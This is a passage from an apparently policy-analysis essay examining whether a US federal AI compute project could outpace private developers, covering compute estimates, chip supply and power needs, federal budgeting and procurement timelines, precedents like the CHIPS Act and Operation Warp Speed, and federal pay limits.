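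Only the first calculation, which gives 17 million chips, shows what federal money could buy on the open market. The 27 million chips in the second are mostly ones that American companies would have bought anyway. The project gets them by pooling private resources, so that figure shows what a merger could do.

It also describes a program that puts every chip it owns into one run. A real developer needs many smaller runs first, to learn which methods still work at a larger scale. Berg and Ho acknowledge this and cite GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model whose training took longer and needed more human effort than expected, as a possible example. More money can't remove all of the delay from these smaller runs, because each one depends partly on the results of the last.

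### What 2026 has changed

The calculation assumed that spending would begin in 2025, but it did not, and the Pentagon requested far less for AI computers than the calculation assumed. Even on the original schedule, chips delivered in the last months of 2027 would have arrived too late for a 100-day run to finish that year.

Suppose instead that Congress funds the project from 2027 to 2029 at NASA's peak share of today's GDP. If chip performance per dollar keeps improving by 30% a year, the same formula gives about 2.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2029. That is more than in the 2025 version, but it would come two years later.

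Whether this would put it ahead depends on private developers. The largest known training run is that of Grok 4, a model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. Its estimate of annual growth in frontier training compute is fivefold, with a likely range of four- to sixfold. Developers publish little about their newer models, so larger runs may well have happened since. Starting from Grok 4, the private trend would compare with the delayed federal project like this:

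| Annual growth of the largest private run | Private run reaches 2.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | Size at the end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | Spring 2029 | about 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| 4 times | Late 2029 | about 2.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| 2.5 times | Early 2032 | about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP |

Berg and Ho claimed that a national project could bring such a run forward by about two years. That was reasonable for a project that began in 2025 if private runs grew fourfold a year. With fivefold growth, the gain would have been about fifteen months. A project that begins in 2027 would gain no time at either rate, and at fivefold growth the federal run would be less than a third the size of the largest private one.

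The last row of the table shows why the claim might still hold in some form. Epoch AI (2026) finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5 times a year. If the largest run keeps growing twice as fast as the flow of new chips, it must use an ever larger share of them or last longer, and neither can go on indefinitely. Epoch AI's work on training times attributes about a third of the scaling since 2018 to longer runs, and warns that growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. In that case, a well-funded program might get ahead in computing. But a government can't know this in advance, so it would be betting hundreds of billions of dollars that its competitors would slow down.

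The supply forecast is also out of date. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, of which 16 million were probably operating. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million. If the total sold grows about as fast as quarterly sales, it will reach roughly 50 million by the end of 2026 and 125 million a year later. A project with 27 million chips at the end of 2027 would then hold about a fifth of that total. That would be far more than any of those three developers had in 2025, but a weaker position than Berg and Ho expected, because they thought 27 million would be most of the relevant American supply.

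### How much electricity the chips would need

Berg and Ho estimate that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, somewhat more than New York City's average demand. They assume that a server with eight H100s draws 10,200 watts, cooling and other overheads add 10%, hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year, and utilization is 0.4.

The server wattage and overheads alone give about 38 gigawatts. Better efficiency in later chips would cut this to 18 or 19 gigawatts. The only apparent way to get from there to 7.4 gigawatts is to multiply by the utilization rate as well.

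That step looks like a mistake. Utilization of 0.4 means the chips complete 40% of the arithmetic they could theoretically do, often because they are waiting for data from memory or from other chips. They still draw much of their power while they wait, so whoever builds the data center has to supply nearly the full load.

The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports a January 2026 Epoch AI estimate that 15 million H100-equivalents together require over 10 gigawatts. At the same ratio, 27 million would need about 18 gigawatts. Chips bought in 2026 and 2027 should be more efficient than that existing stock, and a 40% improvement would reduce this to about 13 gigawatts. The real requirement is therefore probably 13–18 gigawatts, around twice Berg and Ho's estimate.

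This weakens their argument that electricity would be easy to find. They pointed to 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity that companies already planned to install in 2027, which would cover 7.4 gigawatts but not 13. It affects their premise about money much less. They put the cost of generating capacity for 7.4 gigawatts at about $8 billion. At the same price per gigawatt, 13–18 gigawatts would cost $14–20 billion, less than a tenth of one year's spending at NASA's peak share. Building that much capacity in time and connecting it where the chips are would be harder than paying for it.

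### Would federal money just raise the price of chips?

Berg and Ho say they left out "substantial price effects from increased compute demand". Factories can't quickly make many more advanced chips, and private buyers want nearly all of the current supply. A federal program with $264 billion might bid up prices without adding much to the total number of chips.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that next year's chip supply is completely fixed, that the four hyperscalers spend the $730 billion midpoint of their current plans, and that every buyer spends the same proportion of its budget on chips. If the program spent an extra $264 billion, prices would rise by 36%. The program would get 27% of the chips, and Amazon's share would fall from 30% to 22%. With $132 billion, the program would get 15%, about the same as Meta. These shares ignore other buyers, but they suggest that higher prices alone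 wouldn't prevent the program from taking the lead, because its rivals would pay them too.

Higher chip prices would set the timetable back more. If each year's chips cost 36% more, the run would shrink from 2.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP to about 1.6 × 10²⁹.

A newcomer also faces obstacles that this simple model leaves out. Private companies have signed purchase commitments years ahead, so some of next year's chips are already reserved. They also own the chips they bought earlier, though that advantage shrinks quickly in a market growing this fast. When total sales multiply by 2.5 in a year, 60% of the chips at the end of that year are less than a year old. A late entrant with enough money could catch up in a couple of years if suppliers sold it the chips.

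Unlike a private newcomer, the government could give its program's orders a priority rating under the Defense Production Act, such as the DX rating that the USCC proposed. The program could then get chips without outbidding other buyers. Most of those chips would come at the expense of private developers, which would also slow the program's competitors.

Chip supply can also grow to meet demand, although usually not at once. Broadcom, which makes Google's TPU chips, doubled its quarterly shipments of computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. The number of chips rose by about 65%, and more powerful chips accounted for the rest of the increase. Buyers must have placed those orders well beforehand, so the increase doesn't show that suppliers could respond as quickly to a surprise federal order. A war over Taiwan, perhaps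 the most likely reason for Congress to mobilize, could also cut the supply of chips just when the money became available.

### Paying every year

Private developers hope to pay for their next generation of computers with revenue from the current one. A federal laboratory without commercial customers would need Congress to appropriate money every year, or several years' worth at once.

Past programs give some reason to doubt that the government would sustain this spending. The Congressional Research Service found that funding for the Manhattan Project, Apollo and the energy research of the 1970s rose rapidly and then fell rapidly. The first two had definite, achievable goals: a working bomb, and astronauts who returned safely from the Moon. A lead in AI has no such end point, because a rival's next model can overtake the best one within months.

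Energy research may be the closer comparison, since it had several goals and had to continue for decades. In 2008 dollars, it received about $7 billion a year between 1975 and 1980, but averaged only $3 billion from 1974 to 2008. Funding for most programs fell during the 1980s, as oil prices did. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation, created to support large projects that industry thought too risky, closed in 1986 because of lower energy prices, environmental and administrative problems, and a lack of support from the Reagan administration. An AI program could also lose support if an investment bubble burst or an administration changed its mind.

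A federal program's lack of revenue would make it politically fragile, but the government could still afford it, since it collects $5.4 trillion a year from other sources. The government has also sustained large programs for a long time when enough people wanted them. Apollo, for example, received money for fourteen years. Private funding isn't fully secure either, because the hyperscalers' free cash flow has fallen sharply.

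Cost overruns are another risk. The first estimate for the Manhattan Project was about $148 million, and the final cost was roughly fifteen times that. The War Department could cover the overrun because, in February 1944, congressional leaders gave it effectively unlimited funding for a project they knew almost nothing about, but a modern program would have a harder time keeping its spending secret.

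### Borrowing and other programs

The federal government's finances are worse than the size of its budget suggests. The deficit reached $1.99 trillion in fiscal 2026, or 6.2% of GDP, according to WAM's *US fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to $1.99 trillion* (2026). Debt held by the public equals about 100% of GDP, and a third of it matures within a year, according to a longer version of Ma's article in Collection Industry News (2026). Ten-year Treasury yields were above 5% in October. In February, the Congressional Budget Office had projected 4.1% for the year, and even at those lower rates it expected annual interest costs of $2.1 trillion by 2036.

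A program the size of one developer would add fairly little to the deficit. Borrowing another $50–85 billion a year would raise it from 6.2% of GDP to between 6.3% and 6.5%. At 5% interest, each year's borrowing would add $2.5–4.3 billion to the annual interest bill. Lenders may eventually become unwilling to finance American deficits, but an addition of this size seems unlikely to be the reason.

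Larger unplanned expenses occur in ordinary years. WAM reports that the government paid $145 billion in tariff refunds in fiscal 2026 after a Supreme Court ruling. That is more than a year of spending at the Manhattan share. However, refunds are a temporary legal obligation, while an AI program would be a choice that Congress had to defend repeatedly.

If Congress refused to borrow more, it could take the money from other programs. Nondefense discretionary spending, which covers most civilian agencies, was 3.1% of GDP in fiscal 2024, and the Congressional Research Service expected 3.2% the next year. At today's GDP, 3.2% would be a little over $1 trillion. Matching one developer would mean cutting these programs by 5–8%. Matching the Manhattan Project's share of GDP would take an eighth of their funding, and matching NASA's peak share would take a quarter. Those cuts would meet fierce resistance,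 and many people would reasonably think the lost services were worth more than a government AI model.

The last statutory caps on discretionary spending covered fiscal 2024 and 2025 and have lapsed, according to the Congressional Research Service. No cap now forces Congress to choose between this program and others. Competition from other programs is therefore a good reason to think Congress might not fund this one, but only weak evidence that it could not.

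### A public program with a private rival

The Human Genome Project, an international, government-backed effort with a budget of $3 billion, competed with a private company to read the human genome. In May 1998, seven years before the project's deadline, the biologist Craig Venter and his partners announced a company, soon named Celera Genomics, that would do the job in three years for $300 million, according to Macmillan's *Why is knowing the sequence of the human genome important?*, a textbook chapter. Celera planned to break the whole genome into fragments, read them, and reassemble them by computer.

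Leaders of the public project worried that Congress would prefer Celera's approach and stop funding theirs. Salon's *The great gene race* (2000) recounts that some of their scientists still resisted changing strategy or schedule until a meeting in December 1998, when they agreed that they had to compete. The project moved its deadline from 2005 to 2003 (Smaglik, *Human Genome Project Deadline Moves Up Two Years, to 2003*), and in June 2000 the two sides announced their drafts together. Travis's *Human Genome Work Reaches Milestone* described the result as an amicable tie, although one side had a clear lead and neither had finished.

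This shows that a public program can speed up in response to a private challenger and avoid losing, but not that a bigger public budget wins. The government side nominally had ten times Celera's money and tied, though the budgets are not strictly comparable because the public project had started years earlier and had wider aims. Both sides also had access to the same new sequencing machines, so Celera could not buy up the equipment that mattered.

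Celera's costs were low partly because it could use the public project's data. The public scientists released their data within 24 hours, while Celera wanted to charge for access to its own, according to miniPCR's *The Human Genome Project*. California Healthline's *Human Genome Rivalry Stirs Among Public, Private Teams* reports that the public scientists complained that Venter had relied heavily on their data. A federal AI program could likewise use published research and open-weight models, but it would get much less help than Celera did because the most advanced private developers keep their best methods and models to themselves.

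Venter stepped down as Celera's president in January 2002 as the company moved toward pharmaceuticals, according to yourgenome's *Why was there a race to sequence the human genome?*. The public project carried on, since it didn't have to find a profitable business as Celera did. AI developers have far larger revenues than Celera ever had from selling access to the genome, so a government that planned to outlast them might wait a long time. The private side also has most of the money in AI, whereas the public side had most of it in the genome race.

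### Outspending one developer

Congress could afford to match one leading developer at 2026 prices. The estimated $50–85 billion covers only construction, but even if salaries, electricity and other running costs added a third, the total would be $67–113 billion a year, still a smaller share of GDP than the Manhattan Project took. This is enough to reject, for 2026, the strong claim that the government could not afford to compete.

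The answer could change quickly, because developers' spending is growing much faster than the economy. If the four hyperscalers spend $1 trillion in 2027, as Fitzgerald guesses, and one developer's construction costs grow in proportion, those costs would reach $68–116 billion that year. If they grew by 84% a year, the rate of the hyperscalers' latest quarterly increase, they would reach $92–156 billion in 2027 and $169–288 billion in 2028. The upper figure for 2028 exceeds NASA's peak share. Companies may not be able to sustain that pace, but if they did, Congress would have to commit more to AI than it ever gave the Moon landings, and increase the amount again the next year.

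### Outspending the industry

Outspending the four hyperscalers combined would take more than $730 billion a year, about a tenth of all federal spending. If the government borrowed all of it, the deficit would rise by more than a third, to around 8.4% of GDP. The government borrowed more than that during the pandemic emergency, when the deficit reached $2.77 trillion in fiscal 2021. No American research program has come close to spending $730 billion a year, and the two yardsticks combined would cover only a little over half of it.

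Chip supply would be an even bigger obstacle. A second buyer as large as the four hyperscalers together would double demand, and if supply stayed fixed, it would get half the chips at twice the current price. Outspending the industry is therefore conceivable only in something like a major war, and the government would then have cheaper ways to get the computers than bidding for them.

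## How long federal money takes to become a running data center

Suppose that in early December 2026 the president decides to build a government AI cluster for $50 billion, the low end of what one leading developer might spend in a year on construction for research and training. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in August 2025 that a gigawatt of AI capacity cost $50–60 billion, so the money would buy a little under a gigawatt. Congress could afford this, but Premise 3 is that the money would arrive too late.

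To test that, we need to know the dates of each step between the decision and the first working computers, and which steps Congress could shorten. A slow procurement rule is weak evidence that the government could not move quickly, because Congress can waive it. A shortage of electrical transformers is more serious, but it delays companies too.

### Getting the money

Planning for the president's budget begins about 18 months before the fiscal year it covers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Executive Budget Process Timeline* (2025). Agencies usually send their requests to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, about 13 months before the fiscal year. The president sends Congress a complete budget by the first Monday in February. Congress then works on the authorization and the appropriation.

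Before an agency can sign contracts with appropriated money, OMB has to release the money, which it does in portions, often by quarter. The Antideficiency Act, which stops agencies from spending ahead of Congress, generally requires this step, called apportionment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Executive Budget Process*.

The next budget covers fiscal 2028, which begins on October 1, 2027. Agencies would normally have sent OMB their requests for it in September, so the $50 billion would be a late addition to a budget that the president must submit by February 1. If Congress acted on time, the agency would have its money ten months after the decision. A president who decided in March would miss that budget and have to wait for the one for fiscal 2029, which begins in October 2028. He could avoid the wait by sending Congress a supplemental request, which he may do at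 any time.

Congress rarely finishes its appropriations on time. It has passed at least one continuing resolution in all but three of the 49 fiscal years from 1977 to 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Continuing Resolutions* (2025). Since fiscal 1998, these stopgaps have lasted an average of 118 days before Congress finished the year's appropriations. More recently, the delays have been longer. Since 2013, the government has spent an average of 43% of the year, or about 157 days, under stopgap funding, according to the Peter G. Peterson Foundation's *Continuing resolutions were designed to be stopgap measures*. The hypothetical program would get its money in late January 2028 with a 118-day delay, or in early March with a 157-day delay.

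### What a stopgap does to a new program

*House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President* (Smith, 2026) reports, for example, that leaders of both parties began preparing a stopgap for fiscal 2027 in July 2026 because a funding dispute the year before had led to a 43-day shutdown. The House first passed its own version 220–205. The Senate rewrote it and passed it 90–6, and the House accepted the new text 370–48 on September 1. President Trump signed it the next day.

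The law keeps agencies running at roughly fiscal 2026 levels until December 11. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027* (2026), the August text of the bill, bars agencies from using the money to "initiate or resume any project or activity" that had no funding in fiscal 2026. A separate provision bars the Pentagon from starting production of items it had not funded before, raising production rates, or making certain new multiyear purchases. The GovCon Wire article *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the signed law kept the ban on new production.

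The rule is meant to keep an agency from using stopgap money to sign contracts, hire people and start construction on a $50 billion program before Congress has decided whether it wants the program. The Pentagon's sovereign AI line had no fiscal 2026 appropriation, so the rule would probably stop it too, unless the Pentagon could fit the work into an existing project.

But Congress can write exceptions, which budget officials call anomalies. The August text has several:

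- It lets the Pentagon spend up to $2.853 billion on "National Security Systems", a legal term for military, intelligence and classified computer systems, despite the ban on new starts.
- It lets the Energy Department keep alive a contract to expand the electricity supply at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which the department might otherwise have had to terminate.
- It covers cost increases in twenty shipbuilding programs.

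The White House asked for more exceptions, known as anomalies, on November 23, in case Congress passed another stopgap. Its list covers 22 Pentagon programs, according to *White House Sends Congress ‘Anomalies’ Requests for Stopgap Funding* (Rosenberg, 2026). It includes over $21 billion for two submarine programs and authority to buy a new class of battleship, so an anomaly can be very large and can start something new. Rosenberg mentions no AI data centers, though more Pentagon requests will follow, according to the document.

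The list also supports the Senate appropriators' complaint about stopgaps and reconciliation money. Golden Dome began production with funds from the 2025 reconciliation law, and the White House says production could not continue without an extra $5 billion in the stopgap. An AI program started with reconciliation money could face the same problem.

Agencies can also sometimes get around the ban by starting new work with money left over from earlier years, according to the Congressional Research Service. The uncommitted half of the 2025 reconciliation money for defense would have covered the whole program, but Congress had assigned it to other purposes, and agencies have only limited authority to redirect funds.

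On November 30, none of the twelve regular appropriations bills for fiscal 2027 was law. The House had passed three and the Senate none, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits*. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican on the Appropriations Committee, said he had heard nobody talk about finishing the bills and expected a stopgap funding bill until February or March (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). By early December, negotiators were discussing a stopgap until late March but had no deal, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026). Some Democrats wanted to add limits on funding for the Iran war.

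OMB's list assumes a stopgap through March 31. According to the law firm Akin's newsletter *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026), that would let the incoming Democratic majorities shape the final bills. It would also keep the ban on new programs in place for half the fiscal year.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, surveyed 74 defense acquisition programs for *Defense Budget* (2026), and 36 reported that stopgaps had affected their schedules, such as through late contracts or late deliveries. The sample doesn't represent all defense programs. GAO also found that when a stopgap lasted more than three months, the Pentagon committed its research and procurement money more slowly early in the year and then rushed to catch up. Contracting offices can become a bottleneck during that rush, and a new $50 billion program would add to their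 work.

A majority in Congress that wanted the program could fund it faster by adding a paragraph to the December stopgap or passing a separate law, but Congress usually lacks that agreement. A recent request for almost exactly the same amount suggests how hard it is to get. In November, after a technical failure grounded flights nationwide, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy asked for $50.1 billion in emergency money to overhaul air traffic control. Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026), another law firm's newsletter, reports that members of both parties in both chambers were skeptical, and that key members wanted to know what had caused the failure before they approved anything. That was reasonable, and the request was only days old, but the response suggests that an alarming event alone doesn't produce $50 billion within a week or two.

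### From an appropriation to a contract

Once it has the money, the agency must choose a contractor. Most federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), a rulebook that covers everything from advertising a contract to closing it out.

The usual measure of contracting speed is the time from solicitation, when an agency asks for offers, to award. GAO studied this for Defense Department contracts and orders worth more than $250,000. Between fiscal 2019 and 2022, the median fell from 41 days to 32, Federal News Network reports, but for contracts above $50 million it rose by 70 days.

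| Purchases | Time from solicitation to award |
|---|---|
| All defense contracts and orders above $250,000, 2022 | 32 days |
| Competitive defense contracts, 2019–2022 | 31 days |
| High-value competitive defense contracts, 2019–2022 | 322 days |
| Federal contracts of $100 million or more | 308 days |

The two middle figures come from the Congressional Research Service's *Noncompetitive Federal Contract Awards*, which takes them from GAO's study. (GAO reports them as medians, though the CRS paper calls them averages.) The last figure comes from a Federal News Network interview in which an analyst described lead times rising in steps as contracts grew. Because a separate set of contracts had nearly the same lead time, ten or eleven months is a fairly safe guess for a very large purchase. It may still be too low for this one, because it leaves out the time the agency needs to decide what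 it wants and write it down before the solicitation goes out.

Competitive bidding takes up much of this time. Federal law generally requires agencies to let all qualified companies bid, so an agency has to publish criteria, compare proposals and document its choice. The law has exceptions for urgent needs, national security, and cases where only one supplier can do the job. An agency that wanted Nvidia chips quickly could probably use one of these exceptions for at least part of the purchase.

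Losing bidders can also protest to GAO. If they do so soon enough, the agency must normally stop work on the contract until GAO rules, which takes up to 100 days. The agency can override this stop for urgent reasons. GAO's rulings are formally recommendations, but agencies nearly always follow them. For fiscal 2025, GAO reported only one refusal, by the Air Force in a dispute over satellite terminals.

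A court case can take far longer. In July 2018, the Pentagon asked for bids on JEDI, a cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. It chose Microsoft in October 2019, Amazon sued, and a judge stopped the work in February 2020. The Pentagon gave up on JEDI in July 2021 and signed replacement contracts with four companies, including Amazon and Microsoft, in December 2022. That was almost four and a half years after it asked for bids. JEDI is an extreme case, but it's also one of the closest precedents for a giant federal purchase of AI computing, because it had a few very rich bidders that could all afford good lawyers.

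The agency may also need to apply the Cost Accounting Standards, which govern how contractors assign costs to government work. A company without a compliant accounting system could need months to build one. Congress raised the dollar thresholds for these rules in December 2025, but a contract worth billions is still far above them. The standards exempt most commercial products and services, so off-the-shelf chips or rented cloud capacity could be exempt, but a custom data center for secret work might not be.

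Security approvals can also add time. Before a federal computer system handles real data, an official has to accept its risks and authorize it to operate. For classified work, the building, the network and many of the staff need approval too. Careful planners can do much of this during construction. Congress or the president could also relax the standards to save time, but that would undermine one of Aschenbrenner's main reasons for wanting a government project, which was to protect models from foreign spies.

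The administration has tried to speed up federal procurement. In April 2025, President Trump ordered officials to cut the FAR down to what statutes require and what is otherwise essential. Agencies began using the shorter text through temporary waivers before the formal rulemaking, and the Pentagon adopted it in February 2026. The overhaul should remove some paperwork, but it can't remove the requirement to compete contracts, the right to protest or the Cost Accounting Standards, because those rest on statutes. GAO's timings predate the overhaul, so they don't measure its effect.

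### Other transaction agreements

The Pentagon and some other agencies can avoid many of these rules with an "other transaction agreement," which Congress lets them use for research and prototypes. The two sides negotiate the terms, including who owns the results, and the Cost Accounting Standards apply only if they choose them. The Pentagon used one in June 2025 when it hired OpenAI to develop prototype AI tools for up to $200 million.

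If the agency chose the prototype's builder through a competition and the prototype works, the agency can order full production from the same company without holding another competition. So it could order one small cluster as a prototype and then buy the remaining $49 billion worth as production. Senior officials would have to approve agreements of that size.

Oracle's protest in 2018 shows how this can go wrong. The Pentagon had used a small prototype agreement with REAN Cloud to justify a production agreement for cloud services worth up to $950 million, which it soon cut to $65 million. GAO upheld Oracle's protest because the prototype agreement had not provided for follow-on production and REAN hadn't finished the prototype. GAO can't review most decisions about these agreements, but it can decide whether an agency had the right to use one.

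Even when everything goes well, an other transaction agreement shortens only the time between having money and signing a contract. The agency must still wait for an appropriation, and the ban on new starts still applies. It also needs people who can negotiate with companies that know far more about AI data centers than it does. After signing, the contractor still needs a site, chips and power.

### The CHIPS Act

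The CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidizes chip factories in the United States, is a recent test of how quickly the federal government can start a large technology program. Congress funded the program in the act itself, so it did not have to wait for annual appropriations.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2020 | Members of Congress introduce the first version of the bill |
| January 1, 2021 | Congress authorizes the program without funding it |
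| August 9, 2022 | President Biden signs the CHIPS and Science Act, with $39 billion for factory subsidies |
| February 28, 2023 | The Commerce Department invites the first applications |
| December 11, 2023 | Commerce announces its first preliminary terms, with BAE Systems |
| September 24, 2024 | Commerce makes its first final award, up to $123 million for Polar Semiconductor |

The first final CHIPS award came more than four years after the bill was introduced and 777 days after Congress provided the money. The multibillion-dollar awards to TSMC and Intel followed in November 2024. The Commerce Department had to set up an office, hire financial experts, judge whether each company needed the subsidy, negotiate terms that protected taxpayers, and review the environmental effects.

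This is probably too pessimistic a guide to the hypothetical program. Commerce was dividing grants among competing companies with different factory plans, and an agency that wants one cluster has a simpler job. Waiting for subsidies also didn't delay all the construction. TSMC began building its first Arizona factory in April 2021, more than a year before the act passed, and was producing chips there around the time its award became final. A company with its own money can start before the government finishes its paperwork, which helps a contractor-run project or a partnership much more than a laboratory that depends on appropriations alone.

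The CHIPS Act shows that appropriating money isn't enough to make a program move quickly. Most of the two years went into setting up and running a careful selection process. Congress could have asked for a less careful one, and partly did so in October 2024, when it exempted many of the subsidized projects from federal environmental review.

### Operation Warp Speed

The best evidence that Washington can move quickly is Operation Warp Speed, the program to develop and buy Covid-19 vaccines. Congress passed the CARES Act, a relief package of about $2 trillion, in late March 2020, with a 96–0 vote in the Senate. In April the government promised Moderna up to $483 million to develop its vaccine, and on May 15 President Trump announced Warp Speed. In July the government agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses. Regulators authorized Pfizer's vaccine on December 11, which was 210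 days after Trump's announcement, and Moderna's a week later. By then the program's budget had grown from about $10 billion to roughly $18 billion.

Operation Warp Speed used more than one form of contract. Pfizer's was an other transaction agreement, placed through a consortium of medical companies that already had an arrangement with the Army. Moderna's $1.5 billion order in August was a conventional contract under the Federal Acquisition Regulation. Both went quickly, so the form of contract can't have been the main reason for the speed. Ordinary procurement law already lets agencies move fast in an emergency, and officials were willing to use it.

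The larger change was that the government took on financial risk for the companies. Companies normally wait for trial results before they expand vaccine production. Warp Speed paid several of them to manufacture during the trials, even though some doses might be useless. Pfizer turned down federal money for development and would be paid only for doses that regulators allowed, but the government had already agreed to buy those doses.

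Several things made this possible, and an AI program would share only some of them:

- The money was available before most of the contracts. Congress had given health agencies large, flexible sums in March, so they didn't need a new law for each deal.
- Much of the science was done. Researchers had spent years on messenger RNA and on related coronaviruses, and Moderna could design its vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence.
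- The companies already had scientists and factories. The government did not try to hire its own vaccine researchers or build its own production lines from nothing.
- Everyone agreed on what success meant. A vaccine had to pass a large trial, and an existing regulator would judge the results.
- Thousands of Americans were dying every week, and few politicians wanted to be responsible for a delay.

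An AI program could have the first of these if Congress chose, and a contractor-run project would have the third. The fourth is harder because a lead in AI has no fixed end point and no regulator certifies it. Companies also had little reason to resist federal help during the pandemic, but a government AI project might compete with the firms it needed as contractors.

Warp Speed missed its first goal of 300 million doses by January 2021. GAO counted 63.7 million released by the end of that month. The government had also reserved production space at a Baltimore factory run by Emergent BioSolutions, where contamination later ruined about 15 million doses of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. These failures were worth accepting to get vaccines a year or more early. A president who asked Congress to accept similar waste for an AI cluster would need a reason that members found almost as compelling.

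Operation Warp Speed shows that the government can go from an appropriation to multibillion-dollar contracts in about four months, which refutes the strong reading of premise 3, at least for contractors. The precedent offers very little support for a laboratory staffed by civil servants, because Warp Speed didn't build one.

### How fast companies build

The fastest private build is probably xAI's first Colossus cluster in Memphis, Tennessee. The company says it installed 100,000 Nvidia chips and had them running in 122 days in 2024, then doubled the number in another 92 days. Large data centers usually take much longer.

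xAI saved time by using an empty factory instead of putting up a new building. The local grid couldn't supply enough power at first, so the company brought in gas turbines on trailers. Environmental lawyers accused it of running them without the required air permits, and the county approved 15 turbines only in July 2025, about a year after the cluster started. A federal contractor could rent an old factory and some turbines too. It would have more trouble ignoring a dispute about permits, since opponents could sue the agency as well as the company.

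The 122 days also leave out the time xAI needed to raise money, find the site and order chips, whereas the federal dates above start with a political decision. xAI's cluster was several times smaller than the one $50 billion would buy.

A better comparison is the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. The developer Crusoe designed it for 1.2 gigawatts, and OpenAI uses it through Oracle. Construction began in June 2024, and OpenAI was running its first workloads there by September 2025, about 15 months later, while construction continued. On this evidence, a company that already has land, power and chip orders can get the first part of a gigawatt-scale cluster running in a little over a year, and the rest takes longer.

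The top-ranked model changes much more often than that. In the second half of 2025, first place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score from many tests, went to xAI's Grok 4 in July, OpenAI's GPT-5 in August and Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November. At that pace, about a dozen models would have taken first place during the 777 days between the CHIPS Act and its first final award. A cluster that opens late is still useful, because its owner can train whatever model is newest at the time. The bigger problem is that competitors' clusters will have grown in the meantime.

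### Permits and power

Federal data centers face a delay that private ones often avoid, because the National Environmental Policy Act requires agencies to study the environmental effects of their major actions, including projects they build or pay for. A company that builds on private land without federal money or permits usually doesn't need such a study, though it still needs state and local permits.

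The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which President Trump signed on December 3, 2026, makes this less of a problem. It sets a two-year timeline for major environmental reviews and a 150-day limit for many lawsuits against federal approvals, according to Down To Earth's *US House passes bill to fast-track energy projects, limit environmental scrutiny* (2026). It also gives agencies 90 days to issue any remaining approvals, The Ritz Herald reports. Two years is still far too long for a program meant to catch up with private developers, but smaller studies take less time, and Congress could exempt the cluster, as it did many chip factories.

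The same law treats electricity for companies and government more alike. *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects* (Neenan, 2026) reports that new data centers will need plans to pay for the extra power they use or to build their own supply. Both options require new equipment, and in 2025 buyers were already waiting years for large gas turbines and transformers. An appropriation doesn't shorten that wait, though a priority order might move a federal project to the front of the queue. Companies also have to wait for suppliers, as Microsoft did for computing capacity this year.

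### Two schedules for the $50 billion

The program's total delay depends mostly on whether Congress treats it as ordinary business or an emergency. In the ordinary case, suppose the fiscal 2028 stopgap lasts the average 118 days, the agency sends out its solicitation when the money arrives, and the award takes 322 days. In the fast case, Congress passes an emergency appropriation by the end of March 2027, and the agency signs an other transaction agreement three months later. This schedule is optimistic but close to what happened in 2020. In both cases, the contractor has a suitable site and gets the first computers running after 15 months, as at Abilene.

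| Step | Ordinary schedule | Fast schedule |
|---|---|---|
| President decides | December 2026 | December 2026 |
| Money becomes available | Late January 2028 | End of March 2027 |
| Agency signs the contract | December 2028 | End of June 2027 |
| First computers run | March 2030 | September 2028 |

A protest to GAO could push the ordinary schedule back to the summer of 2030. An agency that planned well could bring it forward, for example by asking for bids before the money arrived. A site without power could add years to either schedule, and to a private developer's.

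On the ordinary schedule, budgeting and contracting take about two years, and Congress could remove roughly a year and a half of that. Construction takes the same 15 months for everyone. A company that made the same decision in December 2026, with its site and financing ready, might have its first computers running in March 2028, six months before the fast federal schedule and two years before the ordinary one.

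The ordinary federal schedule is a year and a half longer than the fast one. If chips improve 30% a year, the later program would get almost 50% more computing for its money. But the largest private training runs would become eleven times larger in that time if they keep growing fivefold a year, and four times larger even if growth slowed to 2.5 times a year. A $50 billion program on the ordinary schedule would therefore start much further behind than its budget suggests, while one on the fast schedule would be about six months later than a well-prepared company.

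## Pay, hiring and the people a federal program would need

Even with money and a site, a federal program would need people who know how to train a frontier model, and private developers employ most of them. Premise 4 is that the government cannot hire them. Critics usually cite federal pay as the reason, since it is far below what developers offer, though Congress could change the pay laws.

### What an agency may pay

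The General Schedule sets pay for most white-collar federal employees. It has fifteen grades with ten steps in each, and it adds a percentage to base pay that depends on the local labor market. Base pay in the top grade, GS-15, runs from $126,384 to $164,301 a year, according to *2026 Expert and Consultant Daily Wages*, a table from the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

Federal law caps salary, including the local supplement, at Level IV of the Executive Schedule, a separate pay scale for cabinet secretaries and other senior officials. The Office of Personnel Management's *Salary Table No. 2026-EX* lists Level IV at $197,200. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *General Grade Salary Table 2026-DFW* shows that a GS-15 employee in the Dallas area reaches this limit at step 8, so the last two steps bring no raise.

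Congress has made exceptions for people with rare skills. An agency can appoint a specialist to a senior-level or scientific post, which pays up to $228,000 if the agency has a certified appraisal system and $209,600 if it doesn't, according to a Federal Register notice. OPM can also approve "critical-position pay" up to Level I, the salary of a cabinet secretary, for a position that needs extremely rare expertise and is critical to an agency's mission.

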